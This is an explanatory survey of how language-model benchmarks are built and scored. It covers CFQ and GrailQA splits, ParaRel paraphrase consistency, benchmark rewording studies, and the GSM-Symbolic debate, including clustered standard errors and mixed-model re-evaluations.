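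Defenders of CFQ usually reply that it was built to test new combinations, not to resemble the questions people ask. The researchers selected questions for the variety of their rule combinations and spread them evenly over levels of complexity. A collection of real questions would contain far fewer unusual combinations, and nobody could trace every rule behind them. People can understand questions that no one has asked before, so it seems fair to expect the same of a machine.

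That reply is reasonable if the claim is only that a model can't recombine parts it knows. But the paper also calls CFQ "realistic", and the CFQ generator filters out some unnatural questions, so its builders cared somewhat about naturalness. CFQ is realistic mainly in comparison with SCAN, which consists of commands like "turn left twice and jump". CFQ avoids ambiguity and has no negation or comparatives. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) contrasts such controlled settings with databases where the intended meaning may be expressed by an unfamiliar relation or by a path through several relations.

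Results on generated questions may not carry over to human-written ones, so they may be of little help in choosing a model for real users. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared how 18 splits of four datasets ranked six kinds of model. The datasets did not include CFQ, but they did include SCAN, with some MCD splits. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, average agreement was 0.54 among splits of human-written datasets, 0.22 among splits of generated ones, and 0.19 between the two groups.

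### GrailQA's three levels

GrailQA, a set of 64,331 Freebase questions, tries to combine planned splits with more plausible questions. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (*Beyond I.I.D*, 2020) had graduate students reject any generated logical form that a real user wouldn't plausibly ask about, and online workers reworded the questions. (The audit described earlier found most of its sampled answers incorrect, but the main score compares logical forms, not answers.) A quarter of the test questions are at the i.i.d. level, which means they resemble the training questions. Another quarter are compositional, which means training covers all of their relations, classes and functions, but not the specific logical form. The remaining half are zero-shot, with at least one relation, class or function that training lacks. CFQ excludes this case by keeping atoms the same. GrailQA's compositional level is probably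 milder than an MCD split, since only the complete logical form has to be new. One of the researchers' models got 51.8% of logical forms right at the i.i.d. level, 31.0% at the compositional level and 25.7% at the zero-shot level. When they replaced BERT, its pretrained language model, with simpler word representations, the scores fell to 50.5%, 16.4% and 3.0%. Pretraining made almost no difference at the i.i.d. level, so a random split would have shown almost none of its benefit.

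## How ParaRel compares answers to paraphrases of one fact

ParaRel keeps the fact the same and changes only the wording, whereas CFQ tests new combinations of familiar parts. A language model that completes "Homeland originally aired on ___" with "Showtime" should complete "Homeland premiered on ___" the same way. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark to measure how often models do this. emrQA used its paraphrase classes mostly to vary its questions, but ParaRel scores models by comparing their answers within a class, so any flaw in a class directly affects the score.

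### One wording per fact in LAMA

ParaRel extends LAMA. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA to measure how many facts a model had picked up from its training text. Most of LAMA's facts come from Wikidata. The researchers wrote one template for each of 41 relations, producing sentences such as "iPod Touch is produced by ___". The model ranks about 21,000 words as candidates for the blank. BERT-large, the best model they tested, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts.

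Petroni and colleagues knew that other wordings would produce higher or lower accuracy, and argued that accuracy with one wording gives a lower bound on the factual knowledge a model contains. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) supports this, since combining several wordings raised accuracy on LAMA by 8%.

The score is a lower bound on what the model knows only if the right answers come from knowledge, and some of them were probably guesses. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT gave "French" as the native language of the French actor Jean Marais but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose surname sounds Italian. In 12% of the facts they examined, the subject's name contains the answer, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple".

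Poerner and colleagues removed those facts, along with facts about people whose names gave the answer away. They identified these names by prompting BERT for the language, city or country in which each name was common. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%, and BERT-large's from 30.6% to 23.0%. The score of a version of BERT that received a code for each person or thing instead of its name fell by less than one point, so much of BERT's drop seems to come from losing the clues in names rather than from the remaining questions being harder.

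### Writing and checking the wordings

ParaRel has 328 templates, which its makers call patterns, for 38 relations. The number per relation ranges from 2 to 20. The researchers collected them in four steps:

1. They started with LAMA's template for each relation.
2. They added the correct paraphrases from the automatically made collection in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact, and turned some of these into templates.
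4. They wrote more paraphrases themselves.

Two more experts then corrected the list and dropped any template they couldn't agree on.

To check the result, graduate students judged whether pairs of completed sentences were paraphrases. They accepted 95.5% of 156 pairs that were meant to match, and gave the expected answer for 98.3% of 61 control pairs taken from different relations. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers asked students to look again at any unexpected answer. The students also compared each new wording only with LAMA's original, whereas the benchmark compares every wording with every other.

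### Consistency and all-wordings accuracy

If a relation has n wordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. For one fact, the score is:

```
consistency = pairs with the same answer / (n(n − 1) / 2)
```

Suppose a model completes four wordings of one fact like this:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Homeland originally aired on ___ | Showtime |
| Homeland premiered on ___ | Showtime |
| Homeland debuted on ___ | Showtime |
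| Homeland was first shown on ___ | HBO |

Four wordings make six pairs. The three "Showtime" answers form three matching pairs, so the one different answer lowers consistency from 100% to 50% (3/6).

All-wordings accuracy counts a fact as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording, so this fact scores 0. LAMA measures accuracy on the original wording alone, which would give this fact a score of 1. If the model had answered "HBO" all four times, its consistency would be 100% and both accuracy scores would be 0.

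ParaRel measures consistency on the 31 relations for which each subject should have one right answer. It leaves out relations such as "shares a border with", which can have more than one right answer. The model must choose from a list of answers that fit the relation, so it can't complete "Homeland premiered on" with a day of the week.

These are the averages across relations in 2021. RoBERTa and ALBERT are later relatives of BERT.

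| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Consistency | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large completed the original wording correctly for nearly half of the facts, but it completed every wording correctly for fewer than a third. Its consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners. When asked about a Nissan car, it answered "Nissan" after "is produced by" and "Renault" after "is created by".

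The program in the top row always gives the relation's most common answer, so it is perfectly consistent without understanding anything. Training a model to be consistent can cause the same problem. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching answers on three relations and tested it on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. But when they left out the ordinary language training that accompanied this, the model learned to give the same wrong answer to different wordings, and consistency rose to 80.8% while all-wordings accuracy fell from 27.3% to 9.1%.

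Larger models did better. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form…*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, which is almost 200 times the size of BERT-large, on a cleaned version of ParaRel. It scored 75% for accuracy, 71% for consistency and 43% for all-wordings accuracy. Atlas-large, a much smaller model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, scored 81%, 77% and 47%.

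### When the wordings are at fault

A model that answers correctly can look inconsistent if two wordings ask slightly different things. For example, if Renault designed a car that Nissan builds, "created by" and "produced by" would have different answers. This is a milder form of the problem in emrQA, where one class could mix yes/no questions with requests for a list.

Paraphrases with the same meaning can also have more than one correct answer. ParaRel's list of birthplaces includes both Glasgow and Scotland. Elazar and colleagues write that naming a city in one wording and its country in another is not a contradiction, but their measure counts it as one. Hagström and colleagues found answers that overlap like this in 12 of the 30 relations they kept. LLaMA-65B's consistency was 67% on those relations and 74% on the rest, although the relations may also differ in difficulty.

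Some facts had two recorded answers despite the rule against it. For example, the data list both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. The official-language relation had so many duplicates (280 of 900 entries) that Hagström and colleagues removed it.

The other common fault is bad grammar. One template produces "is France citizen", and another "died at Edinburgh". Six relations had templates with faults like these. On those relations, LLaMA-65B gave matching answers to 77% of pairs when both wordings were natural and 62% when one was odd. For BERT-large, the figures were 72% and 48%.

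The paper also gives 39% for LLaMA-65B on pairs in which both wordings were odd, but this looks like a calculation error. The standard deviation beside it is 0.69, which is too large for a handful of scores between 0 and 1. One of the six relations has only one odd template, so it has no such pairs. If the program recorded that relation as −1 and included it in the average, the results for all six models would be close to the printed ones. Without that relation, LLaMA-65B would score about 67%, which would mean that its answers to two odd wordings agree slightly more often than its answers to an odd wording and a natural one. That would make sense, because the odd templates are often nearly identical, such as "died at" and "passed away at".

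Faults in the data can also raise consistency. When the subject's name resembles the answer, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia", a model that guesses from names can make the same guess for every paraphrase. BERT-large was consistent 81% of the time on such facts, compared with 55% for other facts in the same relations.

### Bad grammar or missing knowledge

A model may fail on an ungrammatical sentence because of the grammar, even if it has learned the fact. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, tested this by keeping the facts and changing how the sentences were made. They used MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages that was made by translating the templates and the names separately. This works badly in Russian, where the verb in "was born" has to match the person's gender. The template uses the masculine form,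 which is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

The researchers filled in the English templates, then translated the whole sentences with Google Translate. They gave Llama-2-7B both versions and counted how often it ranked the right answer above up to 50 wrong ones.

| Language | Filled template | Whole-sentence translation |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
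| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

In Czech, the template version understated what the model could answer by about 9 points. Someone using the templates to compare languages might have mistaken this for a lack of knowledge.

Whole-sentence translation can improve word choice as well as grammar, and scores also rose in Vietnamese and Indonesian, which don't have case endings or grammatical gender. When ChatGPT translated the sentences using fixed translations of the names, the gains were smaller (61.5% for Czech), and Croatian fell to 65.3%. The researchers also accepted inflected forms of the right answer. If the wrong options stayed in their dictionary forms, the right one might have stood out by its ending. The experiment shows that clumsy sentences can lower scores considerably, but not how much of the loss came from grammar alone.

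### Rewording existing benchmarks

ParaRel's paraphrases came from people. In more recent studies, language models reword whole benchmarks, which is much cheaper but makes it harder to be sure that the meaning stays the same.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using the original questions and five paraphrases of each written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model changed its answer across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, including 28 of the 34 on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects. Across all models and benchmarks, the average score was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

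Paraphrasing hardly changed the models' rankings. On every benchmark, Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Benchmark scores may therefore be too high but still rank models roughly correctly, at least when the models differ as widely as these did.

Among the larger models, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent, but among the smaller models the relationship was reversed. Several of the weakest were consistent but inaccurate, like ParaRel's most-common-answer program. Their scores were nearly identical, at about 24%, which is what they would get by choosing the same option every time.

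Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. Lunardi and colleagues point out that accuracy was the same on the first paraphrase as on the last, but that would also be true if all five were equally flawed. Some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that were damaged in paraphrasing. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is a problem for an exam question that asks which option is *not* true, and to complete sentence fragments, although one of the benchmarks, HellaSwag, tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a text.

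Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also reports a drop in accuracy, for two 7-billion-parameter models on paraphrased school science questions. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models had memorised the original questions or relied on their phrasing. Faulty paraphrases could also cause such a drop, and the models that answered the questions had also written the paraphrases.

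### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions, for example asking for a letter or a number. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions when they used the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When it wrote out its answer and another language model judged it, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to half a point. The average rank correlation among four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

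Hua and colleagues' result is strong evidence against rigid scoring, and it is relevant to the results of Lunardi and colleagues, who also took the model's most probable next token as its answer. But Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and kept the questions the same, so their result doesn't show that models are unaffected by how a question is worded.

Their human check also found more variation than the averages show. People graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 versions. For 86% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 14%, correctness changed with the instructions, but gains on some questions evidently cancelled losses on others, so the overall score barely moved. Across all six benchmarks, correctness changed for 27% of the sampled questions.

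### Worst and best cases

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, concentrated on these individual changes. They had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, had another discard any rewording that changed the answer, and tested eight open models. A problem counts towards the worst case only if the model solves the original and every rewording. It counts towards the best case if the model solves any of them. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

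| Model | Worst | Original wording | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.2% | 86.2% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% |

Much of the large gap between worst-case and best-case scores comes from the number of attempts. The paper gives the average number of rewordings per problem as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another. A model with a 95% chance of solving each wording, independently of the others, would solve all of 13 wordings 51% of the time and all of 20 only 36% of the time. Extra wordings also raise the best-case score, because on a four-option test, a model that guessed afresh for each of 20 wordings would almost certainly be right at least once.

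Many of the rewordings also change more than the wording. Some turn a problem into something like program code, and others add a persona, such as an artist arranging a bookshelf. The largest drop came from breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions, which made the models miss 48.9% of the problems they had originally got right. In the printed example, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full rewording left out the measurements.

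No person checked the rewordings or the scoring. When the researchers used other language models to reword the problems and score the answers, the share of problems on which a model lost a correct answer fell from 45.9% to between 34% and 36%. The models' ranking by fragility stayed almost the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the effect.

Adding only blank space made the models lose 11.7% of their correct answers. This is a useful control because it suggests that much of the effect of any rewording comes from general instability rather than trouble with the new words.

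Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models depend most on the wording they are given. This is partly arithmetic, since a score of 95% can fall much further than it can rise. GPT-OSS-20B failed at least one rewording of 60% of the problems it had originally solved, compared with 94% for Mistral-7B. The stronger model was therefore more robust by this measure. None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so how much wording still matters for them is unknown.

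### Reporting more than one number

Most benchmarks report a single score, based on whichever wording the builder happened to choose. An average over the class of paraphrases better estimates how a model will do for users, who phrase things in their own ways. In the Homeland example, the average is 75%, while the original wording alone gives 100%.

The average can hide differences in reliability, so the worst case is reported too. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B are only 1.4 points apart on the original GSM8K wording, but Qwen's worst-case score is 27.6% and Granite's is 15.2%. Someone who needs dependable answers has good reason to prefer Qwen. The comparison is fair because both models faced the same rewordings. A worst case over five wordings can't be compared with one over twenty, so the number of wordings should always appear beside the score.

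The spread of scores across different wordings shows whether a gap between two models is larger than the effect of wording. Lunardi and colleagues estimated this spread by building 1,000 versions of each benchmark, each with one randomly chosen wording of every question, and measuring the range of scores. If two models' ranges overlap heavily, a small lead on the original questions is weak evidence that one model is better.

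A class doesn't have to be large for this. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, one rewording per problem revealed 30% of the problems on which a model's success changed, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. With five or ten wordings per question, people could also feasibly check a sample by hand, which neither of the two large rewording studies did.

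## How GSM-Symbolic varies names and numbers in mathematics problems

GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in a problem but keeps the sentences otherwise the same, so a model has to reach a new answer by the same steps. The rewording studies changed the sentences instead and kept the numbers.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built GSM-Symbolic from 100 test problems in GSM8K. GSM8K's problems need only basic arithmetic, and by 2024 they were so widely used that models' training data might have included them and their answers. A model that had memorised an answer would get the original problem right but fail when the numbers changed. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models don't really reason. Later researchers have disputed both the statistics and the conclusion.

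### From a problem to a template

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one of the templates. A cook peels some food at a steady rate and then sautés it in batches, and the question asks how long the whole job takes. The template has six slots:

| Slot | Allowed fillers |
|---|---|
| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | Shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| n1, number peeled per minute | 4 to 15 |
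| n2, number in a batch | 20 to 50, in steps of 5 |
| t, minutes per batch | 5 to 20 |
| total | 60 to 200, in steps of 10 |

It also has two conditions, that n1 and n2 must each divide the total exactly, and a solution procedure:

```
answer = total / n1 + (total / n2) × t
```

Suppose the program picks Claire, onions, n1 = 8, n2 = 40, t = 7 and a total of 120. Peeling takes 120/8 = 15 minutes. There are 120/40 = 3 batches, which take 21 minutes, so the gold answer is 36. If the total were 130, peeling would take 16.25 minutes, and the program would reject the filling. The ranges allow 20,160 combinations of numbers, but only 2,096 meet the conditions.

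The solution procedure serves as a logical form, since a program can run it to get the answer. Unlike in emrQA and GQA, the fillers don't come from source annotations. Whatever the program specifies about Claire's onions is true within the problem, so no missing label can make the answer wrong.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked automatically that the original numbers met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. They also read ten random variants of each template and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Some templates were still faulty. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) corrected the English templates before translating them into other languages. One problem asked how much more likely one dice result is than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference in percentage points. To find such cases, they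 had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 20 variants of each problem and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake.

### Scores on the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each template, or 5,000 questions. They arranged these as 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every template in each set, and tested 25 models. Each model saw eight worked examples before the question. These are some of the results, with the standard deviation across the 50 sets in brackets:

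| Model | Original 100 | Variants | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% (3.0) | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% (3.4) | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% (3.5) | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% (1.9) | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% (1.6) | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% (1.8) | 94.0% | 77.4% |

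In the GSM-Symbolic paper's full table, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants and three scored higher, although the paper reports that every model's score fell. The drops were mostly between 3 and 12 points for the open models and smaller for OpenAI's.

The paper also emphasizes the spread in scores between sets. Gemma2-9b's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15. Chance alone would produce gaps this large. If a model had a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is more than the 3.0 observed. Among 50 such scores, the best and worst are normally four or five standard deviations apart.

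Mirzadeh and colleagues reply, in an appendix added after such criticism, that chance shouldn't affect the scores. Someone who understands how to work out Claire's cooking time can do it for any numbers, so an ideal solver would get all 50 variants right and its scores would barely vary. That seems fair, but while the spread shows that these models solved some variants of a problem and failed others, it doesn't show that they were less reliable than their average scores already implied.

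The researchers made versions that changed only the names or only the numbers, to separate the effects of each. When only the names changed, scores varied from set to set but stayed close to the original score. Scores fell further and varied more when only the numbers changed, and changing both had the largest effect.

### Extra clauses

Two further experiments changed the problems themselves. In the first, the researchers removed a clause or added one or two that affect the answer. For example, one problem gives the per-minute price of a phone call, which drops after ten minutes. The version with one added clause includes a second price drop, and the version with two also includes a discount on large bills. Gemma2-9b-it scored 84.4% with a clause removed, 79.1% on the ordinary variants, 68.1% with one clause added and 41.8% with two, while o1-preview scored between 92% and 96% on all four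 versions.

The second experiment, called GSM-NoOp, added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because of a clause about lower prices last year.

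Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems caused the largest score drops in the paper, over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Showing the models eight solved variants of the same problem without the clause didn't restore the scores of Llama3-8B or Phi-3, although it helped some weaker models considerably.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, rather than repeating steps seen before. They hypothesise that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce the reasoning steps in their training data. They conclude, a little more cautiously, that the models' reasoning is fragile and "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

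### How much 5,000 variants are worth

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the falls could be due to chance by comparing the 50 set scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that a comparison of two datasets needs a test that allows for error in both. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it could easily be several points too high. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under these assumptions, but they don't share them.

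The variants raise a similar problem, because 5,000 questions from 100 templates carry much less information than 5,000 separate problems. If a model can't work out one cooking time, it will probably fail on most of the others. The usual correction is the effective sample size:

```
effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)
standard error = √(p(1 − p) / effective sample size)
```

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of variants per template and p is the accuracy. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike a model's results are on variants of the same template. If ρ is 0, the variants count as separate problems. If ρ is 1, a model gets all variants of a template right or all wrong, so each template counts as one problem. That was roughly the case in the library example at the start, where 12 questions, from three wordings of each of four facts, counted as 12/(1 + 2)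 = 4.

With ρ at 0.5, the 5,000 questions are worth 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 196. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error rises from 0.6 points to 2.9. The table shows what other designs would achieve with the same ρ and accuracy:

| Templates | Variants of each | Questions | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 3.0 points |
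| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 196 | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 909 | 1.3 points |

Going from 10 variants per template to 50 hardly increases the effective sample size, and no number of variants could raise it above 200 for 100 templates. Writing more templates increases it much more. emrQA's training questions were redundant for a similar reason.

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic for GSM-Symbolic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 25 models and reported each model's average score and standard deviation across the 50 sets. Because every set contains the same templates, the standard deviation reflects only differences between variants, and comparing it with the total variation gives an estimate of ρ. The estimates range from about 0.2 to 0.7 across the models, with a median of 0.5.

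When the groups differ in size, or when nobody knows ρ, researchers can calculate a clustered standard error directly from the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method from the social sciences to the testing of language models:

```
SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )
```

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every pair of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

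Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

People usually want to know how a model handles school mathematics in general, which requires the larger error. The smaller error is appropriate only for results about these 100 problems, since the choice of templates then adds no random variation.

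The difference between two models' scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. Because both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. If each score has a standard error of 2.9 points and the models' results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 points for two unrelated tests.

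Few researchers do any of this. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for the purpose, says that most of the evaluation literature still reports scores without error bars.

### The re-evaluation

For each of their 20 models, Długosz and colleagues compared the 5,000 variants with the 100 originals in a way that treats questions from the same template as related. They used a mixed model, a statistical model that combines an effect common to all the questions with a separate adjustment for each template:

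```
log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u_t
```

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term u_t describes how easy template t is for that language model. Its values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0, so most are small and a few are large. Including u_t accounts for differences in difficulty between templates, so b measures only the difference between originals and variants.

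The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds, so e^b is an odds ratio. For Gemma-2-9b it was 0.43. If the model had an 80% chance of solving an original problem, or odds of 4 to 1, its odds on a variant would be 1.72 to 1, a 63% chance. The overall score fell by only 8 points because many templates were so easy or so hard for the model that lower odds made little difference.

To see how far each result could be due to chance, Długosz and colleagues refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time using 100 templates drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. They resampled whole templates rather than single questions, for the reasons given in the last section.

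Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant fall. The last column gives the odds ratio after a further adjustment for the size of the numbers:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, adjusted for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
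| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |

Testing 20 models gives chance 20 opportunities to produce a significant result. After a correction for this, only phi-2's fall remained significant.

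Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell by 7.1 points but still missed the threshold, because 100 original questions are too few to establish a fall of that size. The 19 falls also aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have unusually easy numbers, all the models would score lower on the variants.

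The rerun also casts doubt on some of the first paper's figures. In that paper's table, five basic models have the same average and standard deviation on the variants, to the last digit, as their versions trained to follow instructions, probably because of a copying error. The duplicated figures include those behind the table's largest fall, Gemma-7b's from 50.0% to 25.6%, and its largest rise, Llama3-8b's from 61.0% to 74.6%. In the rerun, Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama-3-8B's score fell. Długosz and colleagues suggest that different versions of the models could explain such discrepancies.

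### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic of 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below a given value differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two datasets.

The shift arose because Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the number ranges in their templates. Conditions like those on Claire's onions rule out most fillings, so they needed wider ranges to get enough variants. They argued that this was harmless because models such as Gemma2-9b rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size, but their own figures suggest a small effect. When they checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by about 2 points,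 compared with a total fall in accuracy of 8 points.

To adjust for this, the re-evaluation gives each question a score for the size of its numbers and adds it to the mixed model:

```
γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n in the question
```

In the example with Claire's onions, the numbers are 8, 40, 7 and 120, so γ is 0.90 + 1.60 + 0.85 + 2.08 = 5.43. Each extra digit adds 1 to γ. The measure excludes fractions, decimals and numbers written as words.

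With γ included, four of the eight falls were no longer significant. Długosz and colleagues say that larger numbers account for the significance of half of these cases. This is true, but larger numbers account for a smaller share of the falls themselves. Gemma-2b's fall lost significance although its odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, because the first result had been close to the threshold. Of the four falls that lost significance, the adjustment removed about half of Phi-3.5-mini's effect, two-fifths of Mistral's and a fifth of each of the other two, measured on the statistical model's logarithmic scale. It removed none of the effect for Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3-8B.

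The researchers then tried four new formats for the eight worked examples before each question. For five of the eight models, the fall was no longer significant in any of them. In two of the formats, the model wrote a short computer program that did the arithmetic. With the simpler of these two, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, so its 20-point fall disappeared.

Format made a large difference to scores. Llama-3-8B scored 55% on the original problems with the standard examples and 21% with reworded ones, partly because it often gave no answer. The benchmark showed a 7-point fall in one format and none in another, so it is a weak basis for a claim about reasoning in general.

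The re-evaluation covered only 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It left out OpenAI's models and didn't examine the added clauses, which had produced the largest drops in accuracy.

### Searching for harder fillers

A random sample of variants may miss the ones that a model finds hardest. Mondorf and colleagues search for them with a method called logic-preserving difficulty scaling, or LPDS. It relies on the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. The search works like this:

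1. Collect the model's answers to 200 variants of a template that it solved, and average its internal values over each answer.
2. Take a variant and change one slot at a time to get many similar ones. Discard most of them using a quick estimate based on the question alone.
3. Have the model answer the rest, and measure how far its internal values are from those of the correct answers.
4. Keep the 16 variants with the greatest distance, and repeat from step 2.

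The distance, known as the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how much the correct answers differ among themselves:

```
distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)
```

Here h is the list of averaged internal values for the new answer, μ is the mean of those lists over the correct answers, and Σ describes how those lists vary. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a wrong answer had a greater distance than a correct one 80% of the time.

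After six rounds, that model's accuracy on the variants the search had kept was 0% for the typical template. Across all the variants the search tried, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored an average of 17.6 points lower than on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 9.7 points lower on the same number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, the drops were 9.0 and 2.2 points. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had the smallest drop under the search, at 2.3 points.

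The questions were chosen because the model was likely to fail them, so these scores show how badly a model can do rather than how well it usually does. The search also doesn't control for the size of the numbers. In the researchers' examples, answers at a medium distance mostly contained small arithmetic mistakes, while those at a great distance had more serious errors. All seven models are open models from 2024.

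### Newer models and irrelevant clauses

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeated part of the original 2024 study with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the last of which was then among the strongest models. Apple had published the templates and variants but not the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Scores fell almost as much as in 2024.

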